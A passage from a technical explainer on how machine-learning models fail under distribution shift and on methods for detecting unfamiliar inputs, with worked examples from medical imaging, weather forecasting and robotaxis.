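Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder than the originals. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test. Two teams can therefore follow the same written instructions and produce tests on which scores differ by ten points, even without a change of hospital, country or decade.

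*VeRA* (2026) makes a similar check on language models by generating new versions of mathematics problems that require the same calculation on different inputs. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the average accuracy of 16 models fell by 14.2 points, and every model got worse. Accuracy fell by only about one point on a control set of less widely circulated problems that went through the same procedure. The drop was also twice as large for the competition year whose problems had been in circulation longer. Familiarity with the published problems is therefore the likely cause, whereas Recht and colleagues had found little sign of such familiarity in image classifiers.

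### New places and a nearly straight line

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten real-world datasets that tests models on changes that occur in practice, whereas a re-collected test tries to keep everything the same. In one dataset, models learn from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018. In another, they learn to name animals photographed by automatic cameras and are tested on pictures from cameras at other sites, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that large gaps in accuracy persist on natural shifts, even for methods that do very well on artificial ones.

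It was less clear how a model's accuracy on familiar data relates to its accuracy on shifted data. Bounds like Ben-David's allow almost any relation unless the two kinds of data are very similar. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple methods that copy the label of the most similar training example to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, stretching both axes near 0% and 100%, where small gains are harder to make.

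In most cases, plotting models' scores in the new setting against their scores in the familiar one gave points close to a straight line. The line accounted for over 99% of the variation between models on the re-collected ImageNet test, and for 98% on the later satellite images. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved it along the line but not off it. Developers could therefore pick the model with the best familiar score and expect it to be the best in the new setting too, though usually with a lower score.

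Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to this relation. It was weaker when they added certain kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, and in one version of the wildlife data. It failed most clearly on Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue samples from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. Among models that were 95% accurate on samples from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

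### Equally good models that disagree

Many parameter settings fit the training data equally well under the same loss, and the resulting models can agree on familiar inputs but disagree on new ones. Researchers call this problem underspecification, a term that D'Amour and colleagues applied to it in 2020.

The Camelyon17 hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph tissue. Suppose tumour samples from the training hospitals have both irregular cells and a slightly darker tint. A network could learn to use the cells, the tint or both. Each approach gives the right answer on samples from those hospitals, so neither the training loss nor the test score on such samples distinguishes between them. Which one the network learns can then depend on details such as its random starting parameters. If a new hospital stains every sample darker, a network that relies on tint will report tumours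 in all of them, while one that relies on cells will still work.

A developer who looks only at the familiar test can't tell these networks apart. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the spread Miller and colleagues found. Training on randomly altered copies of the images reduced it considerably, presumably because the alterations made incidental features less reliable, but someone has to guess which features are incidental.

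### Shortcuts

The tint in the invented example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other conditions. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues gathered many such cases under the name "shortcut learning". Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives a standard example. When most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, a network may label any animal on grass as a cow.

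Suppose that in a set of training images, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A network that learns only to tell green from yellow will be right 95% of the time, which removes most of its average loss. Learning the animals' shapes would help with the other 5%, but those images contribute little to the average, and a large network can memorise them instead. The network also does well on a test set from the same source, because the same pattern holds there. But its answers are close to guesses in a zoo where both animals stand on concrete, and they are nearly always wrong for cows on a beach and camels in a meadow.

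Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found a trace of this process in finished networks. One test dataset was Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The network handled these typical pictures with a shared rule but fitted the exceptions one by one, so a small fixed disturbance to the input changed its predictions far more often for the exceptions. Kumar used this difference to find the exceptions and give them more weight in training. The lowest accuracy on any group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when people supplied the correct groups. The method only works if the data contain some exceptions, such as waterbirds in front of land.

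In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, using data assembled in the same way as for published detectors. Many training collections took the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another, so a network could score well by recognising the source, for instance from lettering at the edge of the image. The networks looked accurate until the researchers tested them on images from new hospitals. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists many other kinds of shortcut, including image textures, rare words in text and rules of thumb in medical records.

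### Failures that an average hides

In Miller and colleagues' experiments, models with better accuracy on familiar data nearly always had better accuracy on shifted data. This is odd if shortcuts are so common, because a model that improves by exploiting a shortcut should get worse when the shortcut breaks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks never break the shortcut. The new test may have different lighting or cameras, but the cows still stand on grass. They worked out the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a shortcut, and proved that the straight-line relation between the two accuracies disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed the relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*,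 found that combining noisy data with irrelevant features can also destroy it.

A shortcut may also fail for only some of the new cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell images with a medical finding from images without one. They then tested the models on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across all of these images, models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on the new data, with a correlation of 0.86. The team then searched for images on which this relation reversed and found 55,000, or 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

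The relation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data can be positive overall but negative on most of the new data. Suppose that model A beats model B on familiar data, and both are then tested on 100 patients at a new hospital. On 77 of them, A gets 60 right and B gets 64. On the other 23, A gets 22 right and B gets only 12. A wins overall by 82 to 76, so the hospital buys A, even though B is more accurate on the larger group of patients.

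A computer search for bad subsets will usually find one, so the subset's size and the checks on it matter. The team measured the correlation on models not used in the search, and random subsets did not show the reversal. In the X-ray data, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the chest lining and an enlarged central chest area. In a wildlife collection, the reversed subset contained partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the remaining pictures showed bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. In a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, however, the largest clearly reversed subset was only about 6% of the images. Shortcuts would produce this reversal, but it doesn't identify the shortcut in any particular image.

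### Thresholds at a new hospital

A model can keep most of its ability at a new site and still become useless there. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. They measured each network's ranking of patients by the probability that a random patient with a condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. For the better network, the average over the eight conditions shared by NIH and Stanford fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose, perhaps because radiologists there had agreed on the labels, whereas the NIH labels came from automatic searches of written reports.

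But to use a ranking, a hospital needs a threshold, a score above which the program reports the condition. With the thresholds set at NIH, the same network detected 42% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, or one patient out of 121. The other network detected none at Stanford. To see how this can happen, suppose that patients with edema score around 2 at NIH, others score around 0, and the threshold is 1.5. If different equipment lowers every score by 2, the patients with edema still rank highest, but hardly any of them reach 1.5. Some errors went in the other direction, and one network caught more cases of partial lung collapse at Stanford than at NIH. A hospital that knew its thresholds were wrong could set new ones using some labelled X-rays of its own.

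Losses can be much larger on other measures. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a measure from 0 to 1 that reflects how many of a model's positive predictions are correct. Models trained on the PadChest collection lost more than 0.5 on this measure when applied to two other collections. The measure also depends on how common each disease is, so part of any change may come from the patients rather than the model.

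Chapagai and colleagues also found that heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced the network, were not a reliable way to catch such errors. The peak of the better network's heat map was inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings, whereas other radiologists pointed to the right area for 88.8%. A heat map concentrated on the chest was hardly any evidence that a positive report was correct. When one network's map was more concentrated, its positive reports were slightly more often wrong at NIH but more often right in Hanoi, so using the maps made a warning system set up at NIH perform worse in Hanoi.

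### Confidence far from the data

Softmax can give an aeroplane a confident label because it compares only the known categories. Many networks have another source of high confidence, which gets stronger with distance from the training data. These networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of each unit's output therefore has two straight pieces. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

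Now take any input and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor t. The input travels outwards in a straight line, and because there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the difference between the scores for "cat" and "dog" is

z_cat − z_dog = αt + β

for some fixed α and β. With two categories, softmax gives "cat" the probability

p(cat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αt + β)))

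If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the network assigns "cat" a probability of 67% at t = 1, 99.5% at t = 10 and 99.996% at t = 20. If α is negative, the probability of "dog" approaches 100% instead as t grows. This happens unless α is exactly zero, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce that value. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved the general result in 2019.

The proof concerns inputs at unlimited distances, but real pixels have a maximum brightness. It also leaves out networks that rescale their internal signals for each input, as most language models do. Even so, confident answers to strange inputs are easy to find in current systems. In a test described in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model for drafting radiology reports confidently called an apple-shaped object in an artificial X-ray a prosthesis. Its developers explain that the model substituted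 the closest concept it had learned for one it had never trained on.

A model can also be confidently wrong on fairly ordinary inputs. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) points out that many programs for detecting unfamiliar inputs fail when a strong shortcut is present, because the shortcut keeps the model confident in its wrong answer.

### Removing the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a weather model whose training data included only weaker tropical cyclones could forecast a stronger one. They controlled what the training data lacked, whereas researchers in all of the earlier studies had to infer it. Their model, FourCastNet, is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. Feeding each prediction back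 in produces a forecast for several days. They trained it on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

The team measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. They made one training set by deleting every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale, and a quarter of the data. As a control, they made another set of the same size by deleting moments at random while keeping every strong cyclone. Two further sets left out strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. The team trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data, with different random starting parameters, and tested all 25 on the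 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in one day. Networks trained on the full data or the control set forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5. Networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly recover. Over five days, none of them forecast a pressure below 980 hectopascals, which is above the Category 5 threshold of about 970.

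The results were similar across all 20 storms. When a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in the training set, the network predicted that the cyclone would weaken towards the strengths in its training data. A few forecasts did reach 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

Nothing in the output indicated that these forecasts were unreliable. The usual scores did not show it either, since the networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of strong ones. The smaller training set did not cause the failure, because the control networks had equally little data. The networks' training data also still included pressures just as low, in winter storms outside the tropics. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air,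 while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

The networks trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better in that ocean. They forecast that every tested storm would strengthen, and many of their forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the networks trained without strong cyclones from that ocean did about as well as those trained on the full data. They had learned something about strong cyclones that held in more than one ocean. This surprised the team, because the inputs implicitly contain the location, and the networks could have learned that the western Pacific has only weak cyclones.

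Sun and colleagues also found that, near the centre of the storm, the forecasts violated the balance between pressure and wind that holds in real cyclones. Networks trained with strong cyclones did about as badly as those trained without them. Adding this balance to the training as a constraint might therefore not be enough to make a network forecast storms stronger than those it has trained on.

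### Forecasting a record

The team expected other AI weather models to have the same weakness, but had tested only one model. In their next study, they first examined a storm in April 2024 that brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the highest total in the training data was 33. Two newer models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

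Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found many similar storms elsewhere in the northern hemisphere that had brought at least as much rain. They suspected that GraphCast had learned from those, so they reduced the rainfall in such storms outside Dubai to at most 30 millimetres and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly. This test is less clean than deleting the storms, because the model learns something false about them from the altered data. But the data for Dubai itself had not changed, so the lower forecast must have come from what GraphCast learned about other places.

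Sun and colleagues call this "translocation" and distinguish it from extrapolation, which would mean forecasting a strong event after training only on weaker ones. They found no evidence of extrapolation. GraphCast underestimated the heaviest storms even when they were within the range of its training data. For five storms that each brought over 90 millimetres of rain, it forecast between 30 and 60, though its training data included a similar storm with 126. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to neural networks' tendency to learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, which smooths out local peaks.

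Several studies from October 2026 are more favourable to AI forecasts of extremes. Older AI models give a single forecast, and training pushes it towards the average or middle of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 46 degrees and a 70% chance of 36, the average is 39, so such a model will not forecast a record of 45 even if its estimate of the chances is perfect. Newer probabilistic models produce many possible forecasts, some of which can show 46. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that these newer models clearly beat the leading European physics-based system on record-breaking heat, in every region and at every forecast length examined. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that they also do better on most weather variables, even beyond local historical records.

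*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compares single forecasts from AI models and a physics-based model, and finds that their ranking depends strongly on the measure. The physics-based model forecasts records much more often, so it usually ranks higher if researchers look only at days when a record fell. The AI models generally rank higher if false alarms count for more than misses.

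*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI model FGN with the European system on 41 tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN forecast the storm's position better for about 90% of them, but it still underestimated the strongest winds. More suitable training data can reduce that problem. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. It forecasts cyclone intensity better than specialised physics-based models.

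These results overturn the general claim that AI models fail on record-breaking weather, but they are consistent with the experiment that removed storms from the training data. The newer models trained on data that included strong cyclones, and a record for one place is often well within what has happened elsewhere. Another deletion experiment would be needed to test whether a probabilistic model could forecast a Category 5 storm after training on nothing above Category 2.

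### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and had cars back on the roads by the next afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025).

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of a large power cut. But a car would sometimes request confirmation before it went ahead. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests spiked and formed a backlog. Some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

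As a hypothetical example, suppose that staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the fleet normally sends five. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 requests are unanswered, and a car that sends a new one will wait an hour for a reply. Each car is still following a cautious rule that works well when only a few others are sending requests.

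In most of the failures in this section, the data violated the identical-distribution part of the i.i.d. assumption. The power cut also violated the independence part. On a normal day, one car's uncertainty has little to do with another's, so requests are spread out over time. During the power cut, thousands of intersections changed at once, and every car had the same software and the same reasons to send a request. Testing one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed the problem, however many times the test was repeated.

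The stopped robotaxis also blocked each other, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The commentary notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Fortune (2025) quoted Waymo as saying that the scale of the power cut had created unusual conditions. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that the scale of the disruption was concerning.

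Within days, Waymo announced a fleet-wide software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also said it would revise its confirmation checks to suit the fleet's current size. The update addresses power cuts, but a different kind of event that led hundreds of cars to request confirmation in the same minute could still produce a backlog.

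## Can a model tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Waymo's cars could request confirmation at a dark traffic light because engineers had foreseen that situation. Most models have no way to request help in situations that nobody foresaw. The failed cyclone forecasts looked no less reliable than the good ones, and softmax can assign an aeroplane a 92% probability of being a cat. If a program could detect that an input was unlike its training data, it could decline to answer or pass the case to a person. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It involves scoring an input to decide whether it comes from outside the training distribution. They have also used it for other purposes, such as distinguishing machine-written text from human text.

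### Four ways to score an input

A detector computes a score for each input. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar input. The detector accepts inputs that score above a threshold and flags the rest. Because the developer doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like, she usually has to set the threshold using familiar inputs alone, for instance so that 95% of them pass.

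Researchers mostly report two measures of how well a detector works. The first, AUROC, is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose higher scores mean more familiar, and three familiar pictures score 8, 6 and 2 while two OOD pictures score 3 and 1. The familiar picture scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

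FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Suppose FPR95 is 60% and a camera takes 1,000 familiar pictures and 100 unfamiliar ones. The detector will flag 50 of the familiar pictures and only 40 of the unfamiliar ones, so more than half of its alarms are false.

Three of the best-known scores use the logits zₖ, the raw scores that a classifier computes for its known categories before softmax turns them into probabilities p(k):

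- Maximum softmax probability: s(x) = maxₖ p(k)
- Maximum logit: s(x) = maxₖ zₖ
- Energy score: s(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here is what they give for three pictures shown to the cat-or-dog classifier:

| Picture | Logits (cat, dog) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 8.0, 5.5 | 92% | 8.0 | 8.08 |
| Aeroplane | 3.0, 0.5 | 92% | 3.0 | 3.08 |
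| Blurred photograph of a cat | 1.0, 0.9 | 52% | 1.0 | 1.64 |

Softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 2.5 for both the clear cat and the aeroplane. The maximum logit and the energy score also depend on how large the logits are, so a threshold of 5 on either would accept the clear cat and reject the aeroplane. But all three scores rank the blurred cat as less familiar than the aeroplane.

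The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features instead, the list of numbers e(x) in the layer just before the logits. For each category c, the developer computes the average features μ_c of its training images. She also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how far they vary together. The score is

s(x) = − min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

If the features vary independently, this distance measures how far the input is from the average on each feature in standard deviations. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 3 units from the cat average adds 3², or 9, to the squared distance. For a feature with a standard deviation of 5, a difference of 5 units adds only 1. The detector uses the distance to the nearest category, and the minus sign gives distant inputs low scores.

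### Open-set recognition

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formally defined the problem before deep networks became dominant in image recognition. It defined open-set recognition as the task of recognising known categories when the test also contains categories absent from training. This task covers only semantic shift, whereas OOD detection can also include changes such as new lighting. But open-set recognition requires a program to classify the familiar inputs as well as reject the unfamiliar ones.

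Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training categories / (test categories + target categories) )

Dietterich's insect classifier was trained on 54 taxa and had to recognize the same 54. The openness is about 71% if the test categories are the 1,200 freshwater insect species of the United States, and 96% if they are the world's 76,000 species.

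Scheirer and colleagues also defined "open space risk", the share of the region a classifier assigns to a category that lies far from any training example. Suppose one measurement runs from 0 to 100 and all the training dogs lie between 10 and 20. A support vector machine that separates them from smaller animals might label everything above 10 as a dog. If everything above 20 counts as far from the training dogs, then 80 of those 90 units are far away, and the open space risk is 89%. Their method adds a second boundary. If it falls at 25, the classifier labels only 15 units as "dog", 5 of which are above 20, and the risk drops to 33%. The method chooses the boundaries by balancing this risk against errors on the training data.

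Researchers later designed increasingly complex methods for rejecting unknown categories with deep networks. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether a carefully trained ordinary classifier would do as well. Across three methods and several standard benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known categories and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. This result was not guaranteed, since a network that is excellent on its known categories could have fitted them too closely. They then trained a plain classifier with standard improvements, such as longer training and more altered copies of the images, and scored inputs by the maximum logit. This classifier beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks.

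On ImageNet, the correlation across different types of network was weaker, at 0.88 for new categories that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Vaze and colleagues also found that difficulty depends much more on which new categories are chosen than on how many there are, although openness measures only the number.

### An elephant with wings

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes an explanation for why a good classifier is also good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though it wasn't trained to do so. Under this hypothesis, networks mainly detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A logit is a weighted sum of features, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. A network that has never trained on elephants has no reason to have learned features for trunks and tusks. An elephant gets a low maximum logit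 because the animal's head doesn't activate the features that the network did learn.

This works badly if a new object has all the familiar features plus an extra one. Dietterich gives the example of an elephant with wings. A network trained on ordinary elephants will produce a high "elephant" logit because the usual features are all present, and the wings will have no effect. Similarly, if a picture contains both a dog and an unknown animal, the dog alone can raise the maximum logit enough for the picture to pass as familiar.

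To test the hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer used photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They identified the features that responded to each object by blurring it, leaving its background sharp, and noting which features changed. They gave the network 857 pictures of new categories, such as cats, buses and sofas. Almost all the variation in the scores came from features that normally respond to a known object and raise its logit. In the picture with the lowest maximum logit, weaker activity in these features lowered the logit by 6.2, while all other features of the object together lowered it by 1.3.

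The hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a familiar object will make it look new, as with the blurred cat. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the objects in the familiar pictures, the AUROC of the maximum logit fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

Another prediction is that general measures of distance will do worse than the maximum logit, because they give weight to features irrelevant to the category in question. On CIFAR-10, with six known and four new categories, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 0.88 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.60. Dietterich reports a similar comparison on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with 80 known and 20 new categories. The maximum logit scored 0.72 and the maximum softmax probability 0.67. The local outlier factor, which compares an input's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own, scored 0.44, slightly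 worse than guessing.

Training moves the known categories away from the centre of the feature space into separate clusters, but most images of new objects stay near the centre. In one test, known images strongly activated about ten features on average, and new images only six. This is a problem for distance measures, which rely on new objects lying far from everything in the training data.

Dietterich and Guyer compare this limitation with a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal stripes were later almost blind to lines in the other direction. The comparison suggests that training on more varied data could help. When Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on 80 CIFAR-100 categories in addition to the ten it needed to know, its AUROC for detecting ten new categories rose from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score ignored the additional categories' logits.

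New categories that closely resemble known ones remain the hardest to detect, because they activate many of the same features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the resulting confident mistakes the "familiarity trap".

### Do the scores measure the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, 2025) argue that no adjustment to these scores will make them reliable. Logit-based scores measure how uncertain the network is about which known category to choose, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images. A detector should instead estimate the probability that the input came from a different source. These three quantities can lead to different conclusions about the same input.

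In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell cats, aeroplanes and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had learned to separate animals from vehicles, and features that do this, such as fur and legs, don't distinguish a dog from a cat. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, confidently classified dogs as trucks.

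These were small networks with few categories, so Li and colleagues also tested 14 models on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They used three collections of unfamiliar images: one of textures, one of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, whose objects are more like those in ImageNet. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and above 60% for the maximum logit, the energy score and entropy (another measure of how spread out the probabilities are). On average, then, a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images also passed most of the unfamiliar ones.

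A detector can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, such as a cup beside a laptop, and more than one label may be correct. A network should be uncertain which label to choose, even though the picture is of the type it trained on. When Li and colleagues compared only these images with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of logit-based scores was only about 0.6.

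Li and colleagues then asked how much of the failure any detector could avoid. For each model, they trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do because it has no unfamiliar images to train on. The classifiers still made errors. With features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, where 1 means perfect separation. They call this shortfall irreducible, because no score computed from features can separate images whose features are the same.

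"Irreducible" is a strong word for this result, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find, and earlier layers of the network may retain details that the last layer discards. But the available detectors did much worse than the linear classifier, so there was a large gap even without the disputed 5%.

Part of that gap came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the best combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at spotting textures, plants and animals, so developers can't know which features to use unless they know what kinds of unfamiliar inputs the model will receive.

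### Training on outliers

One remedy is to show the network unfamiliar images, or outliers, during training. In "outlier exposure", the developer adds a second loss term that rewards the network for spreading its probabilities evenly over the known categories when it receives an outlier. With ten categories, the ideal output for an outlier is 10% for each.

Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most collections of new objects, though not handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. But it was less accurate on its own categories, especially under covariate shift. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% on pictures of those categories that came from other collections or had noise, blur or fog. The network had learned to give low-confidence predictions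 for pictures that differed from its training data, including many that it could otherwise have classified correctly.

Developers therefore need to decide what a detector is for. If a new hospital's X-ray machine produces slightly darker images, doctors would usually prefer a correct diagnosis to a warning that the machine is new. Networks are designed to ignore such changes, and one that ignores them well will be poor at reporting them.

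The developer could instead add an extra category for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that category, since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### When several networks agree

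An ensemble is a group of networks that a developer trains separately on the same task. The hope is that they will agree about familiar inputs and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Let H be the entropy of a set of probabilities, which is zero if one category has 100% and highest if all are equal. Then

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

Suppose two networks both give a picture 50% "cat" and 50% "dog". The average prediction has an entropy of one bit, and so does each network's own prediction, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is zero. The picture is probably ambiguous. If one network is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the average still has an entropy of one bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of zero. The disagreement is then one bit, because the training data do not determine how to classify the picture.

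But if both networks give an aeroplane 92% "cat", there is no disagreement to detect. Li and colleagues point out that disagreement usually shrinks as the training set grows, because fewer parameter settings fit a larger set well. With unlimited data from cats and dogs, the networks might agree about every input, even unfamiliar ones such as aeroplanes. In an experiment with three known categories, the researchers fitted a range of plausible final layers instead of one. As they added familiar training data, the range narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse.

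This argument assumes that enough data will single out one answer for every input. That may not happen if the problem is underspecified, as with the tumour samples that had both irregular cells and a darker tint. If some networks in an ensemble relied on the cells and others on the tint, they would still disagree about a dark slide of healthy tissue, and their disagreement would be a useful warning.

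However, an ordinary ensemble may not contain both kinds, because networks with the same design and data often learn similar features. If none of the networks has a feature for wings, they will all classify the winged elephant as an elephant. Dietterich and Guyer therefore expect only modest gains from ensembles unless their members learn substantially different features.

### A perfect model can be a poor detector

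Density models learn p(x), how probable each input is under the training distribution, instead of choosing between known categories. One can then flag inputs with a low p(x) as unfamiliar, but Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why this can fail even with a perfect model.

Suppose familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs are drawn from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect density model of the familiar data ranks numbers by their distance from 0, so it ranks −2.5 as more unusual than 1.5. But −2.5 is far more likely than 1.5 to be familiar, because the unfamiliar numbers lie mostly to the right of 0.

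We can calculate how much this costs. Let X be a random familiar number and Y a random unfamiliar one. The perfect model ranks the pair correctly if |Y| > |X|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. Both of these are normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent, so each is positive with probability 0.921. The AUROC is therefore

0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855

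Moving the model's bell curve far to the left, say to −1,000, makes it an absurd description of the data, but the model then ranks every smaller number as more familiar. It orders the pair correctly whenever Y > X, so its AUROC is about 0.921, which is higher than the better-fitting model's.

It does better only because we knew that the unfamiliar numbers would be on the right. If their mean were −2, the absurd model would score 0.079 and the perfect one would still score 0.855. Bayes' rule shows what the density model lacks:

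p(OOD | x) / p(familiar | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar)

Here π is the share of inputs that are OOD. The density model supplies only p(x | familiar), so someone still has to provide p(x | OOD), the probability of x among inputs that nobody has seen yet.

The same thing can happen with real images. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to the features of a network trained on ImageNet, then made the model less and less accurate by replacing its covariance matrix with progressively cruder ones. It got better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD at every step. They also tested a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained only on ImageNet. It often accurately reconstructed pictures of textures, which it had never trained on, so it was very poor at detecting them as unfamiliar.

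The probability a model assigns to an input also depends on how finely the model divides up the data. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cats and dogs, but the cats belong to 10 breeds and the dogs to 1,000. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will assign a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat. That difference doesn't help detect animals other than cats and dogs.

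### When detection works

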